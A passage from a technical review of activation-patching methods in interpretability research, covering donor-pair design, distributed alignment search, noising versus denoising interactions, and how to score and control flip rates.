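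Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, deliberately avoided one of the guaranteed results. Chen trained prefixes, short sequences of vectors placed before a logic problem, that make a language model abandon a correct answer. To see where this effect could be undone, Chen copied activations from the run without the prefix into the run with it. The experiment skipped the final layer because patching the answer position there is "mechanically close to reading out the unprefixed logits" (logits are the model's scores for possible next tokens).

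At the latest layer Chen tested, copying all the prompt's tokens removed 74% to 82% of the effect in three models. This patch replaces everything except the added vectors' positions, so a large reduction is expected. The remaining 18% to 26% suggests that the last few layers still read those positions directly. Copying the answer position alone removed 5% of the effect in Qwen3.6, 1% in Gemma 4 and 43% in Qwen3-8B.

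A patch near the output can also score close to 100% without a strict guarantee. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests three versions of GPT-2 on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Patching the heads that write the name gave the predicted answer 99.5%, 98.5% and 99.5% of the time. Patching the heads that feed them gave it 93.0%, 73.5% and 64.5% of the time, a large difference between the models that is almost invisible when only the later heads are patched.

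Li also trained an ordinary 8-layer transformer on the THEIA task, and it reached 99.98% accuracy. The matched pairs that couldn't fail on THEIA could fail on this network, because if an experimenter patched one position in a middle layer, later layers could still read d from other positions, which would carry the base's known value.

### Pairs that use different numbers

A test on THEIA can be informative too, if the base and the source have different arithmetic. The only thing v_ord and v_set have in common is c, so when c is the same in both runs, combining v_ord from one run with v_set from the other gives a pair that some ordinary input would produce.

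In the absorbing control, for example, the experimenter patches v_ord from "Unknown OR False" into "True OR True". If c is the same in both runs, the Logic Engine receives the same input as in an ordinary "Unknown OR True" run. The result then only repeats the network's accuracy on that truth-table entry, which Li measured at 99.93%. The same applies to every other entry, so extending Li's pairs to the full truth tables would add no new evidence unless c also varied.

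With different values of c, the Logic Engine receives a combination that it normally never sees:

| | Base run | Source run |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 5 = 12 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| d | 11 | Unknown |
| First operand: a + b ≥ d | True | Unknown |
| S | {3, 8} | {4, 9} |
| Second operand: a + b is in S | False | True |
| First OR second | True | True |

If v_ord carries the first operand in a form that works with any numbers, the patched run becomes "Unknown OR False" and the answer is Unknown. Neither unpatched run gives that answer, so it can't come from copying the source's answer or from a patch with no effect.

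This test could fail because both vectors contain information about the arithmetic result. A linear probe explains 84% of the result's variance from v_ord and 81% from v_set. In the patched run, v_ord would contain traces of 4 and v_set traces of 12. The truth table's prediction will hold if these traces don't affect the Logic Engine's output, but some answers may be wrong if it has learned to use them.

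A second kind of pair checks for this more directly. The source has different numbers but the same truth value for the first operand, for example 4 ≥ 3 where the base has 12 ≥ 11. The patch should then leave the answer unchanged. If the answer changes, v_ord must carry something besides the truth value that affects the output. As with any prediction of no change, this test is informative only alongside pairs where the patch is predicted to flip the answer.

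A high flip rate with different numbers would show that the Logic Engine can use the operand's value regardless of where it came from. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because the Logic Engine might actually use the numbers or might just handle unfamiliar combinations badly. In THEIA, a low rate still wouldn't mean that the operand takes another route, because Equation 4 allows none.

### Shuffled-token donors and random heads

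Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used this approach on language models, with different words instead of different numbers. The models saw three-word patterns made from unrelated words and had to complete another one. Under the ABA rule the third word repeats the first, and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 17% of the time with one example in the prompt and 99% of the time with ten.

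Wessel took the outputs of selected attention heads from a run with ten examples, which the paper calls the donor, and patched them into a run with only one. Some of these heads, the symbolic induction heads, seem to carry the rule. Others, the retrieval heads, fetch the word that the rule specifies.

A matched donor uses the same rule and words as the base prompt, so the correct answer is also the same word. A patch could therefore raise accuracy just by copying that word. To rule this out, Wessel used a shuffled-token donor, which follows the same rule with entirely different words. Its answer is wrong for the base prompt, so copying it would lower the score. Wessel also patched randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit to see whether any patch of a similar size would help.

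The results below are for the ABA rule with one example in the base prompt. The two donor columns show the results of patching only the symbolic induction heads.

| Model | No patch | Matched donor | Shuffled-token donor | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

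In Llama, the words made no difference, so the heads appear to carry the rule in a form that works for any words. The shuffled-token donor gave 69% of the matched donor's improvement in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, so the heads in those two models seem to carry the rule together with something tied to the particular words.

Patching random heads raised Llama's accuracy by 7 points, so some of the 23.5-point gain from the symbolic induction heads may not be specific to those heads. In Gemma, the random patch lowered accuracy, which makes the improvement from the chosen heads more convincing.

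Wessel also used prompts with no examples, only the first two words of a pattern, which don't determine which rule to follow. After a patch from an ABA donor, Gemma completed the pattern with the first word 56% of the time. After a patch from an ABB donor, it completed the same prompts with the second word 73% of the time. Since Gemma's answers to the same prompts depended on the donor, the patch doesn't merely make the model better at the task in general. But the patch might still have copied the answer, because the donors' final two words were the same as the base prompt's.

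An experimenter can build shuffled-token donors for a logical operator in the same way. If the base prompt is about a lamp being on or a door being open, the donor prompt could be about a kettle and a window. The patch should make the model treat the statement about the lamp as having the truth value of the statement about the kettle. Changing the words often changes the number of tokens, so the experimenter must also decide which positions correspond. *Temporal Preference Concepts* does this by aligning the section headings that both prompts contain and spacing the positions between them proportionally.

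### What each kind of pair can reject

| Pair or control | What a high flip rate can reject | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the patched site is the same | A bug in the patching code | How the network uses the site, and whether it also uses inputs that the runs share |
| A live bypass carries the changed operand | The answer depends on that bypass and not on the site | Whether the site carries the operand or the source's answer |
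| Different words or numbers, same truth value or rule | The patch works by copying a specific word or number | Whether the site carries the operand's truth value or the answer's |
| Random sites, for comparison | Any patch of a similar size would have the same effect (if the random sites rarely flip the answer) | What the chosen site carries |

With different words, the experimenter still has to choose truth values that separate the operand from the answer, as in the example with 12 and 4.

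Running both matched and shuffled pairs on the same site helps explain a low flip rate. A low rate on shuffled pairs alone could mean that the site is irrelevant or that it carries the operand in a form tied to particular words. A high flip rate on matched pairs, when a live bypass differs between the two runs, would point to the second explanation.

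## Choosing what to patch and in which direction

After building the input pairs, an experimenter has to choose which part of the network to overwrite and which of the two runs receives the patch, and both choices can change the result. A large site may carry the operand, the operator and the answer together, while a small one may miss an operand represented across many neurons. Patching the same site with the same pair of inputs can also flip the answer in one direction but not in the other.

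### From whole layers to single paths

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large sites and narrowing down. In a transformer, the usual starting point is the residual stream at one token position after one layer. It holds everything earlier layers have added at that position, so a sweep over layers and positions shows where an operand is, but not which component put it there. The next smaller sites are the outputs of individual attention heads and MLPs (an MLP is the block of neurons that follows the attention heads in each layer).

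Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it. Path patching changes the input of only one of those components, so it tests a single connection. For example, head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching whole heads gives the same results in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

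Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a method that isolates complete routes from input to output. One of its tests was indirect object identification, which means finishing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The score measures how far the selected routes depart from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is perfect and a random selection gets about 0.7. The method scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, so a finer site doesn't guarantee a better account of the model.

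Heads and paths may also be the wrong units to patch. Mueller and colleagues point out that a layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups of neurons, too many to try. Even trying them all would miss an operand stored as a weighted mixture of neurons that also hold other information.

### Learning the directions that carry an operand

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 for False and 1 for True, and it has two hidden neurons:

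- h₁ = cos 20° × x₁ − sin 20° × x₂
- h₂ = sin 20° × x₁ + cos 20° × x₂

The network answers True if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. But each neuron mixes the two operands. If the base is "False AND True" and the source is "True AND True", moving the first operand across should change the answer to True. Patching h₁ alone doesn't do it:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
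|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with the source's h₁ | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base with the source's value along the right direction | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The right direction is a mixture of the two neurons, cos 20° × h₁ + sin 20° × h₂, which works out to exactly x₁. To patch along it, the experimenter uses this formula:

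h_patched = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

The k rows of the matrix R are vectors of length 1, at right angles to each other. Multiplying a vector by R gives its k coordinates along those directions, and Rᵀ turns coordinates back into a vector. The formula therefore replaces the base's k coordinates with the source's and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If each row picks out one neuron, this is ordinary neuron patching. If k equals the number of neurons, the formula copies the whole source vector.

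In a trained network nobody knows R in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

1. Write down the causal model, for example a truth table with operand A as the variable to locate.
2. Draw base and source inputs, and look up the predicted answer H(b, s) for each pair.
3. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of directions k.
4. Start with a random R, patch every pair with the formula, and compute the loss, L(R) = Σ CE[N_R(b, s), H(b, s)]. Here N_R(b, s) is the network's probability for each answer after the patch. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the predicted answer, so it is small when that probability is high.
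5. Adjust R by gradient descent to lower the loss, keeping its rows at right angles. The network's own weights stay frozen.
6. Compute the IIA on pairs that the search didn't use.

Geiger and colleagues report accuracies on the training pairs, which is a weaker test than step 6. Wu and colleagues later used a trained mask to set the size of the subspace instead of choosing k by hand. An experimenter can also look for several variables at once by giving each its own directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this version, with a leftover subspace that holds the activity that doesn't affect the answer.

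Geiger and colleagues' main experiment uses the IFF task from the four-shapes example, where each operand is whether two objects are equal, but on a trained three-layer network. In the first layer, the best learned subspaces gave the predicted answer on 100% of patches, compared with 60% for the best groups of whole neurons found by brute-force search. By the third layer, the rate for learned subspaces had fallen to about 50%, which suggests the network no longer held the two operands separately.

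### What else a learned subspace may contain

A subspace can score perfectly and still hold more than the operand. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by searching the subspace for a smaller part that carried one of the raw inputs. In the equality network they found none, with scores of about 50%. The network had computed whether the objects were equal and discarded their identities.

The outcome was different in BERT, where the variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". The subspace for this relation also scored 100%, but it split into a part for each word, and the part for the first word scored 97% to 98%. The subspace contained the two words from which BERT could work out the relation, rather than the relation itself. Similarly, a subspace that passes every test for "the lamp is on" might contain only the words of that sentence.

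Pîslar and colleagues found a related problem when they trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately. By layer 11, only the total passed the test, but it also scored 100% at every earlier layer, even before the model had added anything. Their subspace had 256 dimensions and covered all token positions, so it could carry enough about all three numbers to produce the source's total. Similarly, a large subspace can pass the test for a logical operator's verdict at a layer where the network has only the operands.

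The search can also exploit structure that the network never uses for the task. Geiger and colleagues ran it on randomly initialised networks, which got the equality task right only half the time. The search failed in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The experimenter should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. A subspace that beats this control may still be illusory, because patching it may change the answer through directions that are normally inactive.

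### What MIB found about methods for locating variables

*MIB* compares DAS with four other methods. One copies the full activation vector. The other three each learn a mask that selects which components to copy. The components are single neurons in one method, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) in another, and the features of a sparse autoencoder in the third. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each activation vector using a few features from a very large set. The table gives IIA for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

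| Method | Answer to a multiple-choice question | Position of that answer in the list | Country of a city | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% (100%) | 77% (91%) | 58% (64%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 86% (100%) | 66% (73%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (58%) |
| Principal components | 65% (99%) | 53% (74%) | 48% (54%) | 37% (56%) |
| Autoencoder features | 80% (99%) | 58% (65%) | 50% (57%) | 38% (55%) |
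| Full vector | 77% (100%) | 46% (68%) | 47% (53%) | 35% (45%) |

DAS has the best average in every column. This is unsurprising because only DAS uses the causal model to construct its directions, while the masks only select from existing components. Autoencoder features do no better than plain neurons.

The multiple-choice columns are closest to the problem of separating an operand from a verdict. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the answer there. Some sources change both the position and the letters that label the choices, so the position and answer variables predict different outputs. Copying the full vector works every time for the answer in some layer, but at most 68% of the time for the position.

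In the benchmark, patching failed mainly on the carried digit. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, the patch should remove the carry and change the answer from 42 to 32. A patch with no effect would score about 25%, going by the benchmark's description of its pairs, and no method averaged more than 33% on Gemma-2. Either these models don't add by carrying, or they store the carry in a form that linear directions can't capture, and we can't tell which from the scores.

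In the follow-up competition that Arad and colleagues describe, one team added non-linear functions to the training of DAS and raised the average score for a city's country from 58% to 70%. The simpler of the team's two methods did no better than DAS on the carried digit. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions may find variables that the model doesn't have, and they ask for more controls.

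### Two directions and four runs

After choosing a site, the experimenter must choose a direction. Denoising copies an activation from a clean run into a corrupted run, and shows whether the site is enough to restore the clean answer. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and shows whether the clean answer depends on the site. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive exactly how they differ.

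Let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted input, and let M(a) and M(a′) be the site's activations on those inputs. Y is a number computed from the output, such as the score for True minus the score for False. Y(a) is its value in an ordinary run on a, and Y(a, M(a′)) is its value in a run on a with the site's activation replaced by M(a′).

| Effect | Formula | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|---|
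| Total effect (TE) | Y(a) − Y(a′) | Switches the whole input |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | Denoising |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | Noising |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | Switches everything except the site |

The interaction term is the difference between noising and denoising:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

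The interaction term, INT, measures how much the site's effect depends on what the bypass carries. The total effect is PIE + PDE + INT, so the interaction belongs to the site and the bypass jointly. Noising includes all of it in the site's score.

Papers name these effects differently. Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the treatment at its baseline and changes only the mediator, like giving an untreated patient the aspirin they would have taken on the drug. This is denoising, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues call its effect the pure indirect effect. They follow a later convention, which VanderWeele used in 2013, because noising is now more common. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the change in output from overwriting the mediator, whichever run they start from. Comparing two papers therefore requires knowing which input each base run used.

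### What AND, OR and XOR do to the two directions

Suppose the site M and its bypass B both carry 0 on input a′ and 1 on input a, and a later unit combines them. The four runs then cover the four rows of a truth table.

| How M and B combine | Y(a′): M = 0, B = 0 | Denoised: M = 1, B = 0 | Noised: M = 0, B = 1 | Y(a): M = 1, B = 1 | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
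| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| M implies B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| IFF | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| M + B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under AND, denoising sets M to 1 while B is still 0, so the output stays at 0. Noising sets M to 0 while B is 1, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Under OR, denoising raises the output from 0 to 1 and noising leaves it at 1, because either input is enough by itself. Under XOR, both unpatched runs output 0, so the total effect is zero, but either patch changes the output to 1. An experimenter who patched only pairs with different answers would miss this effect.

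The gate in this table matches the operator that the network computes if the source changes both operands, with M carrying one and the bypass carrying the other. If the source changes only operand A, the gate describes how two routes for A combine, which may differ from the network's operator. For example, in the toy network that answers True when h + A + B is at least 1, h and the direct connection from A form an OR, which is why the patch worked in only one direction. Another network could compute A OR B as "(h AND A) OR B", and then only the patch from True to False would work.

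Heimersheim and Nanda reach the same conclusion about AND and OR by considering two components, A and B, that feed into a third, C. If C is an AND, noising finds all three components and denoising finds only C. If C is an OR, noising finds only C and denoising finds all three. They suggest that AND structures arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when several heads perform the same function.

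They also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head doesn't recover "Prize" while "Peace" is still a random word. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean activation already includes the results of the earlier steps.

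For logical operators, this advice depends on which run the experimenter calls clean. "True AND True" and "False AND False" each have a right answer, so neither is corrupted. Swapping the labels a and a′ turns every noising patch into a denoising patch. The interaction keeps its value, but denoising now detects an AND instead of noising. Describing a patch as "from the True run into the False run" avoids the ambiguity.

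*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned the advice into a method for sorting connections between components. It labels connections AND if only noising finds them, OR if only denoising finds them, and ADDER if both do, meaning that their effects add up. In GPT-2 small, removing one connection from an AND did about as much damage as removing two, and removing one from an OR did almost none. The method requires both searches to return about the same number of connections. If noising returns many more, some ADDER connections are mislabeled AND. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same method.

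Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace these categories with a measured quantity, the interaction, which has a size as well as a sign and applies to any way of combining the site with the rest of the network. They also show that the sign alone doesn't identify the gate. In the table, AND, implication and IFF all have positive interactions, but denoising has no effect under AND and lowers the output under the other two.

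### When the interaction vanishes

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction in a transformer. Let δ_M be the change in the site's output between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in what the bypass carries. Their sum enters the residual stream, and a function Ψ turns that stream into the score Y. If Ψ is smooth, then:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ in the region between the four runs)

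The curvature is the size of the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, which measures how much the slope changes from place to place. The bound comes from comparing the PIE, which is the effect of moving the site by δ_M while the bypass is at its a′ value, with the NIE, which is the effect of the same move while the bypass is at its a value. The two differ only if moving the bypass changes the slope along δ_M. The second derivatives measure that change, and adding it up over the whole region gives INT.

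A scalar example shows this. Let Ψ(z) = z², let z start at 0, and let the site add 1 and the bypass add 3. The four runs give 0 (neither), 1 (site only), 9 (bypass only) and 16 (both). The PIE is 1 − 0 = 1 and the NIE is 16 − 9 = 7, so the interaction is 6. Multiplying the second derivative of z², which is 2 everywhere, by the two additions also gives 2 × 1 × 3 = 6.

If Ψ is a straight-line function, the interaction in the score is zero however far the site and bypass move, but the answer may still show one. Suppose the score is M + B. If the network answers True when the score exceeds 1.5, the answers follow an AND. With a threshold of 0.5, they follow an OR. Flip counts can therefore show an interaction where the scores have none, so an experimenter should record both.

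The interaction is also zero if the bypass is identical in the two runs, because δ_B is then 0. The direct effect is also zero in that case, so PIE, NIE and TE are equal. In Li's matched pairs on THEIA, patching in the opposite direction would therefore also have flipped every answer.

Matched inputs thus attribute the whole effect to the site, but only for the value that the bypass had. Changing the first operand of an OR changes the output by 1 when the second operand is fixed at False and by 0 when it is fixed at True. The difference, 0 − 1 = −1, is the interaction in the OR row. An experimenter can see this interaction only by comparing matched pairs that have different second operands.

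### How much the two directions disagree in practice

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several language models by denoising and again by noising, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | Difference between the two prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
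| Indirect object identification | The two names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One word changes, such as a pronoun | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | The start year becomes 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification | New names, none of them repeated | 0.509 |

In larger models the correlation fell further, to 0.15 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. The tasks differ in many ways besides the similarity of their prompts, so the best comparison is between the two rows for indirect object identification, which differ only in their source prompts.

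However, patching can miss relevant heads when the prompts are too similar. If the names only swap roles, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so patching changes little in the heads that detect the repetition. Noising then ranks all four known induction heads, which help detect the repetition, outside the top 26. With new names, one of these induction heads, L5H5 (head 5 in layer 5), ranks second.

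The next table shows five heads from the version with new names. Effects are in units of the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Denoising (PIE) | Rank | Noising (NIE) | Rank | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | +2.58 | 1 | +0.29 | 12 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | +1.09 | 2 | −0.47 | 142 | −1.56 |
| L5H5 | +0.02 | 19 | +1.08 | 2 | +1.06 |
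| L8H6 | −0.02 | 133 | +1.21 | 1 | +1.24 |
| L10H7 | −1.61 | 144 | −1.25 | 144 | +0.37 |

L9H9 writes the right name to the output. Restoring it in the corrupted run has the largest effect of any head, but corrupting it in the clean run has little effect, which is consistent with other heads backing it up. For L5H5 and L8H6, corruption in the clean run has a large effect, but restoring either alone in the corrupted run has almost none, because other heads have to use their output. L10H7 also has a positive interaction, but it pushes the output towards the wrong name in both patching directions, so calling it an AND would be misleading.

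These are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the known circuit, the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs exceeded the size of its average. An experimenter should compute the interaction for each pair before averaging, since positive and negative values can cancel.

Sites also interact with each other. In the year task, ablating (overwriting with an average activation) the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.37, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.52. Ablating both lowers it by 1.11, more than the sum, because each partly compensates for the loss of the other. In indirect object identification, patching corrupted activations into the 26 circuit heads lowers the score by 4.75, but patching them into all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. An experimenter therefore has to test a group of heads together, because their separate scores don't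 predict the combined effect.

This may explain why patching each connection separately and exactly didn't always find the best circuit in *MIB*. On indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, exact patching scored 0.49, where 0 is perfect, while a fast approximation scored 0.02. *MIB* suggests two reasons: the exact method used fewer examples, and effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of removing many.

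Interactions are mostly absent from transformers that the tool Tracr compiles from written programs. These are common test networks, and researchers know the right circuit in each one in advance. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any site or input pair. Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can therefore arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with something else that also changed, as when it compares two counts. A patching method that works well on these networks may still fail on a trained language model.

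### Running both directions

Adding the reverse patch takes only one more forward pass, because both unpatched runs already exist. The experimenter saves the site's activation from each unpatched run, copies it into a run on the other input, and records the answer and score for all four runs. The table shows how to interpret the answers for a pair whose unpatched answers differ. Y is 1 when a run gives the answer to input a and 0 when it gives the answer to input a′.

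| Patch from a into a′ | Patch from a′ into a | INT | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Flips | 0 | The answer follows the site, or the bypass was identical in both runs |
| Flips | No change | −1 | The site and the bypass can each produce a's answer alone (OR) |
| No change | Flips | +1 | a's answer needs both the site and the bypass (AND) |
| No change | No change | 0 | The answer follows the bypass |

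With three truth values, a patched run can also give an answer that neither unpatched run gave. That result fits none of the rows, so the experimenter should count it separately.

The four runs need to be repeated for each value of the other operand at which the truth table predicts a flip. The flip rate also needs to be computed separately for each direction. If patches from a into a′ always flip the answer and patches from a′ into a never do, the average is 50%, the same as for a site with the opposite pattern.

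## Scoring the flips and stating how certain they are

After running the patches, the experimenter calculates a flip rate from the answer and set of scores for each pair. The rate depends on what counts as a flip and which pairs the experimenter leaves out. Its certainty depends on the number of independent trials, which can be far smaller than the number of pairs.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the base is "True OR False" and the patch should change the first operand to Unknown. The patched run can end in four ways:

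| Outcome | Patched answer | Counts as a flip? |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted new answer | Unknown | Yes |
| No change | True | No |
| A different wrong answer | False | No |
| A collapsed output | Mostly words that aren't truth values | No |

Only the first outcome matches the truth table's prediction. A different wrong answer or a collapsed output shows that the patch disturbed the network, but almost any large enough change would do that.

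Some metrics don't distinguish flips to the predicted answer from other changes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a "first token change rate", the share of patches after which the model's top token differs from the one in the clean run. If 100 patches give 60 predicted answers, 25 unchanged answers, 10 different wrong answers and 5 collapses, the change rate is 75% but the flip rate is 60%. Patches that only did damage could produce the same change rate with a flip rate of zero.

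*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) gives an example from models that control robots. Activations from another task made the robot carry out that task. Random vectors of the same length disrupted its movements but didn't make it perform the other task.

THEIA can't produce a visible collapse, because its output stage always picks the closest of three reference vectors. Even a meaningless vector would produce an answer, which could happen to match the predicted one.

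### A minimum probability for the allowed answers

The same thing can happen in a language model if the experimenter compares only the allowed answers. Suppose the model gives True a probability of 0.90 and False 0.06 before the patch. After the patch, it gives True 0.001 and False 0.002, with the remaining probability on unrelated words. False is now more probable than True, so a two-way comparison would record a flip.

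A probability gate prevents this. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) counts a flip only if the two allowed answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30. With this gate, patching in a random vector flipped only about 2% of answers.

The winning answer can pass the gate with a probability of just over 0.15, so an unrelated word could still be more likely. A stricter rule is to require the predicted answer to be the most likely token overall.

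Patches that fail the gate should stay in the denominator of the flip rate. If 40 of 100 patches fail it and 54 of the other 60 give the predicted answer, the flip rate is 54%. Dropping the failures would raise it to 90%. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) similarly leaves patches that miss its size requirement out of the matched comparisons but still lists them among the attempts.

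### Random vectors of the same length

Even a predicted answer could result from the size of the change, so the experimenter needs a control patch of equal size:

1. Compute δ = h_source − h_base, the change that the real patch makes at the site.
2. Draw a vector v of random numbers with the same number of entries.
3. Patch in h_base + ‖δ‖ × v/‖v‖, which moves the activation equally far in a random direction.
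4. Score the result by the same rules as the real patch.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) explains that matching the random vector's length separates the effect of direction from the effect of size. The paper's experiment draws a new random vector for each prompt, because reusing one would make the random effects look less variable than they are.

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) compares each real patch with 32 random vectors. If the real patch were no better than a random vector, it would have a larger effect than all 32 only one time in 33. The experiment also includes four patches that should change nothing, such as replacing an activation with itself, to catch bugs in the code.

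A random direction is a weak baseline, though, because patching along it barely moves the activation along the direction the network uses. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction's typical overlap with any particular direction is about 1/√d, which is 9% for THEIA's 128-number vectors and under 2% for a vector of 4,096 numbers.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares the effect of adding a vector that pushes a model towards a chosen task with the effect of adding other vectors of equal length. In Qwen, the vector for the right task had an effect of 0.54, but a vector for a different task had an effect of 0.67. A random vector had an effect of only 0.18, so comparing with that alone would have made the result look like a success. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 and none of the alternatives exceeded 0.09.

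A stricter control uses the difference between two real activations, which *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) includes among its baselines. To test operand A, the experimenter could take two inputs with the same value of A, subtract one's activation at the site from the other's, and rescale the result to the length of δ. Adding this vector moves the activation in a direction in which real activations differ, but it shouldn't change the value of A.

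### How far the answer moved

A flip rate records only whether the answer crossed a threshold. The recovered fraction also measures how far it moved:

R = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

LD is the logit difference, here the score for the new answer minus the score for the old one. R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it moves the difference to its value in the source run. R is G/T in the notation of *Whose Effect Is It?*.

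With two possible answers, the patch flips the answer when LD rises above zero. The base run starts below zero, so the shift has to exceed the base run's margin, a condition that *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives for a simplified model. The margin differs from pair to pair, so a small shift can flip one answer while a larger shift leaves another unchanged:

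| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LD in the base run | −4 | −1 |
| LD in the source run | +4 | +7 |
| LD in the patched run | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Shift | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| R | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Answer | Unchanged | Flips |

A higher flip rate does not always mean that a site accounts for more of the effect. The rate would be 0% if every pair were like Pair 1, where the site accounts for almost half of the effect, and 100% if every pair were like Pair 2, where it accounts for a fifth.

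*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) found such a mismatch without any patching, by measuring how personal attributes change language models' choices in medical allocation problems. The study's largest shift in probability was the effect of being a caregiver on DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it flipped only 19% of that model's choices. The model often started further from the threshold.

R can also exceed 1, and it becomes unstable when the base and source have similar scores. If LD is −0.1 in the base, +0.1 in the source and +0.5 after the patch, R is 3, and a few such pairs can dominate an average. Dividing the average shift by the average of LD_source − LD_base keeps them from doing so.

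The formula also works only if the source run gives the predicted answer. In the earlier example with a + b equal to 12 in the base and 4 in the source, both unpatched answers were True and the prediction was Unknown. For such pairs, the experimenter can replace LD_source with the LD from an ordinary run on "Unknown OR False", the input that the patch is meant to imitate.

R can also rise because the patch damages the old answer. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a definition in the prompt competes with a word's familiar meaning. Patching activations from the same item restored the model's preference for the new meaning. When one of those activations came from a different item, recovery fell in all 142 cases. But the score for the familiar meaning dropped at least as much with the mismatched activation as with the matching one. The score for the new meaning distinguished the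 two patches, so an experimenter should record both scores as well as their difference.

### What researchers have recommended

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared logit difference with probability and KL divergence, which measures how much the whole output distribution changes. It recommended logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

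Their example was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of the right name in sentences about Mary and John. In the corrupted run, the right name already had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head's effect was −0.022, too small to pass their detection threshold of two standard deviations from the average. They did detect the head using logit difference, because a logit has no lower limit. A head that raises the scores of all names equally also doesn't change the logit difference.

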